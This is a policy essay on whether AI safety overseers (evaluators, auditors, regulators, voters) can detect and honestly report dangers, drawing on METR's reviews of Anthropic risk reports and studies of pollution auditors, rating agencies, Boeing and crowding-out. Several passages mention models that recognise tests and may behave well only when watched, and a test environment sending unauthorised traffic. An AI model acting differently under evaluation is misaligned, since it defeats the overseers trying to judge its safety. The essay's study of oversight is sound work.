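METR, the non-profit evaluator, has been unusually frank about what it can't detect. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

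Anthropic's 186-page August report treats misalignment separately, as *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In an October review, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

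If METR's methods would produce the same reassuring result whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%, that result would be no evidence for the lower figure. METR was competent enough to recognise this problem, which is valuable, but a government that had made METR's approval a condition of release would still not know whether the model was safe.

Better access improved METR's judgement. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a skilled evaluator would have missed this if they had read only the public report.

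Insiders with full access can also notice a warning sign but miss what it means. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, some of OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from a test environment in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only in a July audit. In the release example, a company scientist could likewise record the odd runs in May, attribute them to a faulty test, and realise in July that the model had been giving real help.

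### The public and disasters that don't happen

Voters who never read a test report could still oversee the officials who do, by rewarding governments that prevent disasters. To test whether voters do this, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004.

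Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on disaster preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A president who wanted votes therefore had a reason to wait for a disaster and spend on relief. Counties don't receive disaster money at random, so the effect on votes is hard to measure exactly, but the contrast between relief and preparation is striking.

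Voters may care about prevention but have trouble seeing its benefits. They can see a relief payment, but they can't identify the houses that prevention saved from flooding. If a government prevents an epidemic by delaying an AI model for three months, voters will see that a cancer drug was delayed but not that an epidemic was prevented, and they may reasonably conclude that the delay was a mistake. If most voters are likely to make this error, Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to trust a larger electorate.

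The public may also misjudge whether oversight is working. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes growing evidence that people are more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, and warns that they may feel this way even if the human changes nothing. A hospital that adds a doctor's signature to every AI diagnosis may gain its patients' trust without catching any more errors. An assembly would be harder to reassure if it had time to ask how many deliberately planted errors the doctor had caught, though nobody has yet tested this on a decision about releasing a model.

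### What training and time can mend

Shorter sessions and fewer requests should reduce fatigue. But in Anthropic's experiment, even testers early in a session missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so rest alone would not prevent most of these misses. The testers may also have needed to know which commands were dangerous, or to have a reason to care.

Training can help with recognisable errors, as the results for very experienced radiologists suggest. A short course may not be enough, since the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, however, so it couldn't measure how much the course helped. Operators could also practise regularly without AI, as the World Economic Forum article recommends, citing pilots who fly without autopilot.

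Experts and the public mainly need better information. Evaluators could score their own forecasts on questions that resolve within months, such as whether outside testers will find a way past a model's safeguards. Developers could give evaluators the unredacted evidence. Governments could publish near misses so that voters have evidence when prevention works.

Other failures become more likely as AI improves, even if overseers stay as good as they are now. In-Mind gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose the question is whether a scan shows a bleed, and the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 69% of the time.

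If the AI's accuracy improves to 99%, it is right in about 96% of its disagreements with the doctor. A doctor who can't identify the other 4% will do best by always deferring, and will then never catch an error. Patients are still better off with the more accurate AI, but the doctor's approval no longer adds any safety, even if the law still counts it as a safeguard.

More time helps only if the overseer can check the answer some other way. A radiologist can order a second scan. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would help someone make a pathogen over several weeks has to run a trial lasting several weeks, and the company may have finished the next model by then. Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers it thought they were testing it. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, another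 three months of testing may only produce more good results.

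## Do overseers stay honest when the overseen can reward them?

An evaluator who understands the odd test runs still has to report them, perhaps to a client who would rather not hear. Whether overseers report honestly is harder to test than whether they notice an error, because a softened report looks just like an honest mistake. The best studies address this by comparing the overseer's measurement with a measurement of the same thing by someone who has nothing to gain from the result.

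### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

That system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

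In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories by lottery, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

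Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at some factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many auditors had apparently invented readings just under the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

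| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Better auditors can't explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories assigned to them by lottery than at factories that had hired them. Stigler, who blamed the position rather than the person, would have predicted this.

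Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. (The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

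This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the engineers started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Factories still pay a fixed price for the audit, but software assigns the auditor.

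### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the early 1970s the rated companies have usually paid. The change came as cheap photocopying spread, which made it easy for investors to share ratings without buying them. A high rating lets a company borrow more cheaply, so an agency can please its customer by rating it generously.

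Rating agencies have long replied that their reputation is worth more than any one customer. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve ratings. A third agency, Fitch, then went from issuing fewer than a tenth of ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study what competition did to the two older agencies.

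As Fitch's share of an industry grew, the older agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative about the value of bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings became less accurate at predicting which companies would default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

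Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. A strict rating may annoy a customer today, while the reputation it builds brings in business later. If rivals are likely to take much of that later business anyway, an agency gains less from being strict. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because many bonds run for ten or twenty years.

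Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead grown in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict, and found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well when competition was high. But in 2015 Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues re-examined the question and attributed the more generous ratings to other differences between industries, so the effect of competition remains disputed.

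Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence about the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia (2011) studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Competition seems to help in some other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which a second agency improved the quality of insurance company ratings, and a study in which competition had good effects on stock analysts. Analysts' income comes indirectly from investors, and their forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Private verifiers of AI models would be more like credit-rating agencies, because the developer would hire them and a mistake about a catastrophic risk might not show for years.

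### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some of the people who check a new aircraft work for its manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets companies such as Boeing appoint some of their own staff as authorised representatives, who check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. These representatives know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

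In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture.

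According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, for example, one representative was competent enough to see a problem and cared enough to raise concerns inside Boeing, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

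Fear may have been one reason for such silences. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A scientist at an AI company who has told a manager about the odd test runs might similarly fear losing a promotion for telling the outside auditor too.

We can't tell from one disaster how often delegation fails, and the staff of one political party wrote this account. Air travel had become much safer over the previous two decades while the FAA delegated much of its work. In January 2020, an expert panel appointed by the US transport secretary supported keeping the delegation system. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if an aircraft model could comply and still crash twice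 in five months, the regulations were at fault.

Congress kept delegation, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives, whom Boeing still pays, and penalises managers who interfere with their work.

### Roads in Indonesia

Citizens who use a public service might monitor it more honestly than professionals do, because they have less reason to flatter the people who run it. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007).

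Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for some villages to hear, before road building began, that auditors would certainly come. In other villages, organisers invited hundreds of residents to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some of these they also handed out anonymous comment forms. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of the surface to estimate how much rock and sand the builders had used. Olken compared the engineers' cost estimate with the officials' accounts.

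In villages that expected no special audit, about 28% of the money was missing. In villages certain to be audited, the share was about eight percentage points lower. Inviting residents to the meetings raised attendance but had little effect on the total missing. The invitations reduced theft from the wages budget, which villagers who had worked on the road could check against their own pay, but not from the much larger materials budget. The comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when village officials did, probably because officials could choose who received them.

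The audits didn't make officials honest either. About a fifth of the money still went missing, and officials who expected an audit gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to than missing money.

Experts seem to monitor better when outsiders can't see the problem without special equipment, as with a road's rock layer being too thin or a model's knowledge of pathogens. Citizens do better when they have personally lost something and know it, as when software wrongly refuses them a benefit. The villagers in Olken's study also had to live alongside the officials they were judging. Members of a national assembly chosen by lottery would not, so they might speak more freely.

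### How honest people drift

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known what they were doing, but people can also become lenient without noticing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman called this "moral seduction" and argued that most auditors do not knowingly sell their opinions. An auditor who likes a client and wants to keep the account looks a little harder for reasons to accept a doubtful figure. The next year, rejecting a similar figure would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong.

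In 2002 Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described an experiment in which volunteers valued a fictional company that was for sale. All the volunteers read the same information, but some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers then asked for their private estimates and offered to pay them for coming close to impartial experts' figure. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors. The volunteers would have earned more by being impartial, so they probably believed their own figures.

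If an evaluator sincerely believes a softened report, the threat of a fine for lying won't change it. Duflo and colleagues treated their experiment in Gujarat partly as a test of whether auditors' ties to clients can survive a change in incentives. The new incentives greatly improved reporting, but the new system also cut those ties, because factories no longer chose their auditors. Pollution readings also leave less room for interpretation than a company's accounts do. A safety evaluator has plenty of room for interpretation when deciding whether a few strange runs are a "serious danger" or a "residual concern".

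Access can also work as a reward. Until 2000, American companies could brief favoured stock analysts in private. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto found in 2006 that analysts who had recommended a company's shares later improved their forecasts more than analysts who had criticised it, presumably because managers told them more. After a new rule banned private briefings, the difference disappeared. AI evaluators who can test a model only with the developer's consent may feel a similar pressure to be favourable.

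The hope of a later job has more mixed effects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in a 2015 study of lawyers at the US financial regulator, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps to show how good they were. Much may depend on what the future employer wants. An AI company has reason to hire a strict evaluator if it wants to find flaws before its rivals do, or a friendly one if it mainly wants someone who gets on well with regulators.

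### Influence on AI policy

A company can also influence the people who write the rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024 about how the AI industry was influencing American policy. They counted how many of the 17 interviews included an expert naming each method companies used.

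| Method | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing what policymakers know | 9 |
| Benefiting from high status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

A company can influence an official without paying them. If a legislator meets ten AI specialists in a month and nine have industry funding, the legislator may sincerely come to share the industry's view of which risks matter. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that would keep out competitors, but most of the experts worried more that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

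Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest. Most of the experts they had interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured in this sense. The interviews show what informed people believed nearly three years ago, before the fights over licensing and export controls. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the study lacks the industry's own account of what it was doing.

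Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news reports. They listed 27 ways companies can influence or escape regulation, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Ten were cases of the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates. Six of these were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials owned part of a company while in office.

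The list is useful to anyone drafting rules on conflicts of interest, because it includes methods that a ban on bribes would miss. The counts are much less informative. Birhane and colleagues took 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. The counts also leave out private meetings that reporters never hear about.

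Deciding what counts as capture was difficult too. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They initially listed exactly the same methods for only 21 articles and had no methods in common for 35. They settled most differences by discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Some categories, such as complaining publicly about unfair rules, describe things a company might do without changing any official's mind. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, although they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

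### Auditors hired by AI companies

Under the White House Accord, AI companies choose their own outside auditors, much as Gujarat's factories once did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it was checking, or ask for an audit too narrow to cover the main dangers. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards.

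Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they needed qualifications, served limited terms and risked losing their certificates. Licensing private AI verifiers could fail in the same way if developers still choose which one to hire and nobody repeats the tests. Anthropic's suggestion that governments could assign evaluators at random is closer to what worked in Gujarat, but it would also need surprise checks.

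Repeating a test on an AI model is easy in one respect, since a second evaluator can examine an identical copy. Suppose a lenient report would win an evaluator $2 million of extra work, there is a 20% chance that a second evaluator repeats the tests, and a firm caught softening a report loses $15 million of future business. The expected loss from leniency is 0.2 × $15 million, or $3 million, so the evaluator earns more by being honest. But if the methods are so unsettled that the second evaluator can identify a softened report only half the time, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the evaluator gains from leniency. The engineers in Gujarat could use the same standard instruments as the auditors, but no method that reliable exists yet for measuring how much a model helps a beginner to make a pathogen.

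Reassigning evaluators often would cause a loss of experience, the same drawback Laux saw in rotating them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business. A lottery might assign an AI evaluator to a developer for three years, during which the evaluator could not sell that developer any other service.

### What industry has to supply

The usual reply is that AI evaluation is too new to do without AI companies, which have the models, much of the computing power and many of the people who understand both. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and lets them see what companies are doing. If a government refused all help from industry, its evaluators might be honest but not know which tests to run.

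This is a good argument for using industry's money, but not for letting each company choose who receives it. Gujarat's factories still pay for their audits. The industry-wide fund that Anthropic suggested could likewise pay for evaluators and for research on better tests. The change could still be hard to get through a legislature. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no other audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

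Industry's knowledge is harder to separate from its influence. A developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain why a test gives strange results, and they may sincerely favour the explanation that allows the launch. Wei and colleagues recommend building independently funded expertise in government and civil society, so that policymakers have somebody else to ask. Until there are enough of these experts, an evaluator could record its own judgement before hearing the developer's explanation, and publish both if the explanation changes that judgement.

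## Does designing for dishonest people drive out honest ones?

Lotteries, repeat tests and bans on side payments all treat overseers as people who might cheat, and an honest evaluator may resent this. Suppose an evaluator often stays late to find out why a model gave a few odd answers. The agency then starts reading evaluators' emails and logging their hours. This evaluator starts going home at five, after running every test on the list but no others. Economists call it crowding out when monitoring, payment or threats weaken people's own willingness to act well. If crowding out is common, rules designed for dishonest overseers may make more overseers dishonest.

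### Why plan for the worst?

Brennan and Buchanan did not need to assume that most officials are rogues. They started from the idea that people value rules for the goods and services those rules help provide. These goods and services are scarce, and each further loss hurts more than the last. If a town loses a tenth of its water, people stop washing their cars, but if it loses nine-tenths, they go thirsty. Harm therefore grows faster than bad behaviour, so if one official behaves somewhat worse than average and another behaves better by the same amount, the harm done by the first outweighs the good done by the second.

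Their main example is an industry of local monopolies. Half the owners charge the price that earns them most, and the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit, so the average price is halfway between the two. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the loss to society grows with the square of the price's distance from the competitive price. An owner who charged the halfway price would therefore do 25 units of harm for every 100 that a profit-seeker does. But half the owners do 100 units of harm and half do none, so the average harm is 50 units, twice the harm done at the average price.

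The error is larger when bad owners are rare. If only 5% are profit-seekers, the average price is 5% of the way from the competitive price to the profit-seeking price, which implies 0.25 units of harm (0.05² × 100). The true average harm is 5 units, 20 times as much. This is a good reason to guard against rare bad owners, but it doesn't justify treating every owner as bad. An analyst modeling the whole industry as one typical owner would get the right total by assuming that owner goes about 22% of the way to the profit-seeking price.

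Brennan and Buchanan also thought bad behaviour spreads. In one of their examples, mildly generous people cooperate only if they expect about 90% of others to do the same, so a small minority of cheats can make everyone act selfishly. Positions of power tend to attract the people who most want to use them, just as the highest bidder for a monopoly is probably whoever plans to exploit it most. On this view, strict rules protect honest people, who can safely behave well once they know others can't take advantage of them.

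### The cost of distrust

Frey (2002), in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, argued that strict rules can backfire, because laws that convey distrust may destroy people's goodwill towards the state. Frey still wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, but thought it should also show basic trust in citizens and politicians.

In *Trusting Constitutions*, Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) gave two psychological reasons for crowding out. People who are forced to do something they would have done anyway no longer need their own reason for doing it. They may also feel that nobody recognises their good intentions, which hurts their self-esteem and makes them less willing to do it. Frey and colleagues expected a control to do more damage when the people imposing it work closely with the people subject to it, and expected people to respond better to rules they had helped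 to make.

Their main evidence came from Swiss taxpayers, whose cantons differ in how much citizens decide directly through meetings, referendums and initiatives. In the most directly democratic cantons, the share of income that people hid from the tax authorities was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after statistical adjustment. In cantons that relied on elected representatives, it was four points above. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no clear effect.

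These figures, from three years between 1965 and 1978, fit Frey's theory but don't test it very directly, because a canton can hold many referendums and still audit its taxpayers strictly. Cantons where people already trusted each other may also have been more willing to keep direct democracy.

Le Grand (1997), in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, described how crowding out might happen in a hospital. Most of the doctors are "knights" who work hard for their patients, but a few are "knaves" who spend their time on the golf course. The hospital then introduces performance-related pay. This gives the knaves a reason to work, but a knight whose pay suddenly jumps may wonder whether she had been working too hard for too little, and start to think more about her own advantage.

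This might not matter if the hospital paid for exactly the right things, because a selfish doctor would then do the same work as a generous one. Le Grand replied that the scheme would have to leave doctors no way to appear to do good work without actually doing it. AI evaluation is far from meeting that standard, because an agency that counts the tests an evaluator ran will miss the worrying questions the evaluator thought of and dropped.

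Le Grand preferred policies that work for both knights and knaves. For example, British family doctors could get public money to improve surgeries they owned, which gave patients better premises and the doctors a more valuable building. Spending through these schemes came to £6,500 a year per doctor, compared with £620 on the upkeep of doctors' rooms in health centres, which the doctors generally did not own. An AI agency could offer evaluators a prize for finding a dangerous flaw that a second laboratory could reproduce. This would give evaluators who mainly want money a reason to do what the others already want to do.

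### Fines for late parents

The best-known experiment on crowding out took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

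| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The explanation Gneezy and Rustichini developed most fully was that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have worried that the centre would exclude their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centres dropped the fine. Many people instead conclude that the fine turned a duty into a purchase, because a parent who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time, at less than the hourly rate for a babysitter.

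If so, the parents had been cautious rather than virtuous, and the fine removed their caution. A regulator could make the same mistake by setting a fixed fine of $50,000 for late safety reports. An AI company that had vaguely feared losing its licence would then know that filing late is cheap.

Fines don't always backfire. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which in 2013 began fining parents who picked up their children late from its 32 children's centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and explained it by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

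All the centres introduced the fine at the same time, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and nobody can tell which feature made the difference. In later online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people also said a fine would make them less likely to be late, although they may behave differently in practice.

### When control offends

In 2006 Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment that tested distrust more directly. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) tried to repeat one version of it, which they describe in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, receives 120 units of money and decides how many to give another player, the principal, who gets two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can force the agent to give at least 10.

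Setting a minimum of 10 units should help the principal, because a completely selfish agent will then give 10 instead of nothing. But in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents gave an average of about 23 units when the principal set no minimum and about 17.5 when the principal set one. The minimum made the selfish agents give more, but many of the others gave less.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer also found that control had hidden costs, but called their study an unsuccessful replication. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner then reported four repetitions with 476 people. Some agents again gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel much of control's benefit. These results suggest that control does offend some people, but that the original experiment probably overstated the damage. The players were mostly students making brief decisions about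 small sums, so none of these experiments shows how years of a manager's distrust affect an employee.

The strength of the control may matter too. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people became more trustworthy when contracts were weakly enforced and less trustworthy when enforcement was moderate. They argue that weak enforcement makes people choose their partners carefully, which rewards honesty. With moderate enforcement, people take more chances on strangers, but cheating is still profitable. When enforcement is strong, even selfish people keep their contracts. A moderate inspection regime for AI could therefore be worse than either a strict one or none, if it leads customers to stop checking for themselves but doesn't deter developers from cheating.

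### Who wants the job?

Controls can also change who applies for a job. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang asked university students in India to roll a die 42 times and report the results, paying them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a student who reported far too many sixes had probably cheated.

Students who appeared to cheat on a task were more likely to want a government job, while students who behaved generously in other tasks were less likely to want one. When civil servants did the same task, cheating also predicted corrupt behaviour in their work. Hiring the most able applicants would not have made the average recruit more honest, so an agency that selected evaluators only for technical skill could not expect to get good motives as well.

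In 2019 Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon, Frederik Hjorth and Asmus Leth Olsen reported the opposite pattern in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries. The more honest students tended to want public jobs, while the less honest ones preferred better-paid private work. Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants. That is a drawback for governments that want to pay AI evaluators more, but higher pay may still be worthwhile if it also attracts people who understand the test results.

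Neither study tested whether controls change who applies, but they suggest that people consider what they could get out of a job. If so, some strict rules may attract a more honest group of applicants. A ban on owning shares in AI companies, for example, is a bigger sacrifice for someone who hoped to get rich from them than for someone who never planned to buy any. Secretly reading employees' messages could have the opposite effect, because an honest person with other job offers may not want to work there.

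### Precautions can cause harm

In *The Constitution of Risk*, the legal scholar Vermeule objects to worst-case design for a different reason. He thinks constitutions should "optimize" abuse by officials instead of minimising it, because officials can misuse any power they can use well. A government with no abuse at all would have to be too weak to do much good.

In the chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule groups objections to precautions under four headings. A precaution may be futile because officials will ignore it in an emergency. It may cause some other harm. It may increase the harm it was meant to prevent. Or it may be unnecessary because courts can deal with abuses after they happen.

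One of Vermeule's examples is the American debate in the 1780s about banning armies in peacetime. Supporters of a ban feared that a ruler would use the army against the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that a country without an army would invite invasion, and that invaders would destroy liberty as surely as a tyrant at home. A more recent example is Bruce Ackerman's proposal that a legislature could extend a president's emergency powers only by a larger majority each time. Vermeule points out that legislators might grant the powers more readily in the first vote because they would expect the next vote to be harder.

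The fourth objection is weak when the danger is an AI-assisted epidemic, because no court can undo one. The evidence for the third objection is uncertain. Vermeule suggests that checks and balances can cause so much deadlock that the public welcomes a dictator, but admits that scholars dispute the evidence from Latin America. A sceptical review, *A Fox in the Hedges*, notes that he keeps returning to the idea that limits on presidents could provoke abuses, while acknowledging that this possibility is "remote".

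Brennan and Buchanan could accept much of this, since they also counted the good actions that strict rules prevent. But they lean towards caution from the start because the worst officials do disproportionate harm, whereas Vermeule wants to compare all the risks before favouring caution. Some people defend a general lean towards caution as a correction for decision-makers' biases, but Vermeule replies that biases can lead to errors in every direction, including too much caution.

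### When a check pays

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. A check on overseers is worth having when

q·r·H > (1−q)·k·L + c

Here q is the share of overseers who are knaves, H is the harm each would do, and r is the share of that harm the check prevents. Among honest overseers, k is the share whom the check demoralises, and L is what the public loses from each demoralised overseer. The cost of the check per overseer is c.

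Suppose an agency is considering having managers read evaluators' messages. It believes 5% of evaluators would sell a favourable report, each doing $1 million of harm, and that reading messages would prevent half of this harm. The practice would also demoralise 20% of the honest evaluators, reducing the value of each one's work by $50,000, and it would cost $5,000 per evaluator to run. The benefit per evaluator is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $25,000. The cost is 0.95 × 0.2 × $50,000 + $5,000, or $14,500, so the check is worth having.

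If a false report would do only $200,000 of harm, the benefit falls to $5,000 while the cost stays at $14,500, so the agency should not check the messages. With these figures, the check breaks even when the harm is $580,000. An equally effective check that offended nobody would break even at $200,000, so an agency may gain a lot by finding a less insulting way to catch the same people.

Catastrophes seem to settle the matter in favour of strict checks, because a large enough H outweighs any amount of hurt feelings. But a demoralised evaluator might also miss a catastrophe. Let s be the chance that such an evaluator overlooks a danger they would otherwise have caught. L then becomes s × H, and if the check itself costs little by comparison, H appears on both sides and cancels out. The check pays only if

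q·r > (1−q)·k·s

With the same figures, that means 0.025 > 0.19 × s, so s must be below about 13%. If demoralised evaluators are more than about 13% likely to overlook the danger, the check makes a catastrophe more likely, however large the catastrophe is.

Nobody has measured k or s for AI evaluators. The repeated control experiments suggest that the damage from one mild control is often small. In Gujarat, so many auditors were filing false readings that a strict system greatly improved reporting. An agency that recruits dedicated people for difficult, open-ended work has fewer cheats for a strict system to catch, and it can lose more goodwill by imposing one.

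### Evaluators, safety staff and officials

An evaluator signs off a model for release only a few times a year, and only those decisions could permit a catastrophe. A second laboratory can repeat the main tests before each sign-off without interfering with the evaluator's work on other days. Reading the evaluator's messages affects every working day, including when the evaluator is deciding whether to mention a half-formed worry about some odd test runs. Agencies should therefore use their strictest controls on rare, irreversible decisions and leave daily judgement fairly free.

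It also helps if a rule binds everyone alike. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and an officer has little reason to take this as a personal insult. An AI company could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and apply the rule to the chief executive as well as to junior engineers. Choosing evaluators by lottery has the same advantage, since it doesn't imply that any particular evaluator favours a client.

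The opposite approach would be to search the laptop of the one safety researcher who complained about a launch. The company might find a leak, but the researcher's colleagues would learn that complaining attracts suspicion. Safety staff are especially easy to discourage because much of their value lies in raising problems nobody asked them to look for. If Frey and colleagues are right about close working relationships, a search ordered by the researcher's own manager would do more damage than a routine check by an outside body. The company could also let safety staff help write the rules on leaks, as the parents in Asnières-sur-Seine helped design their fine.

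Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court constrain all officials who can block a model equally, and still let them act in an emergency. Cutting an official's pay whenever a court overturned one of their orders would be a mistake, because the official would then be safest never blocking a model.

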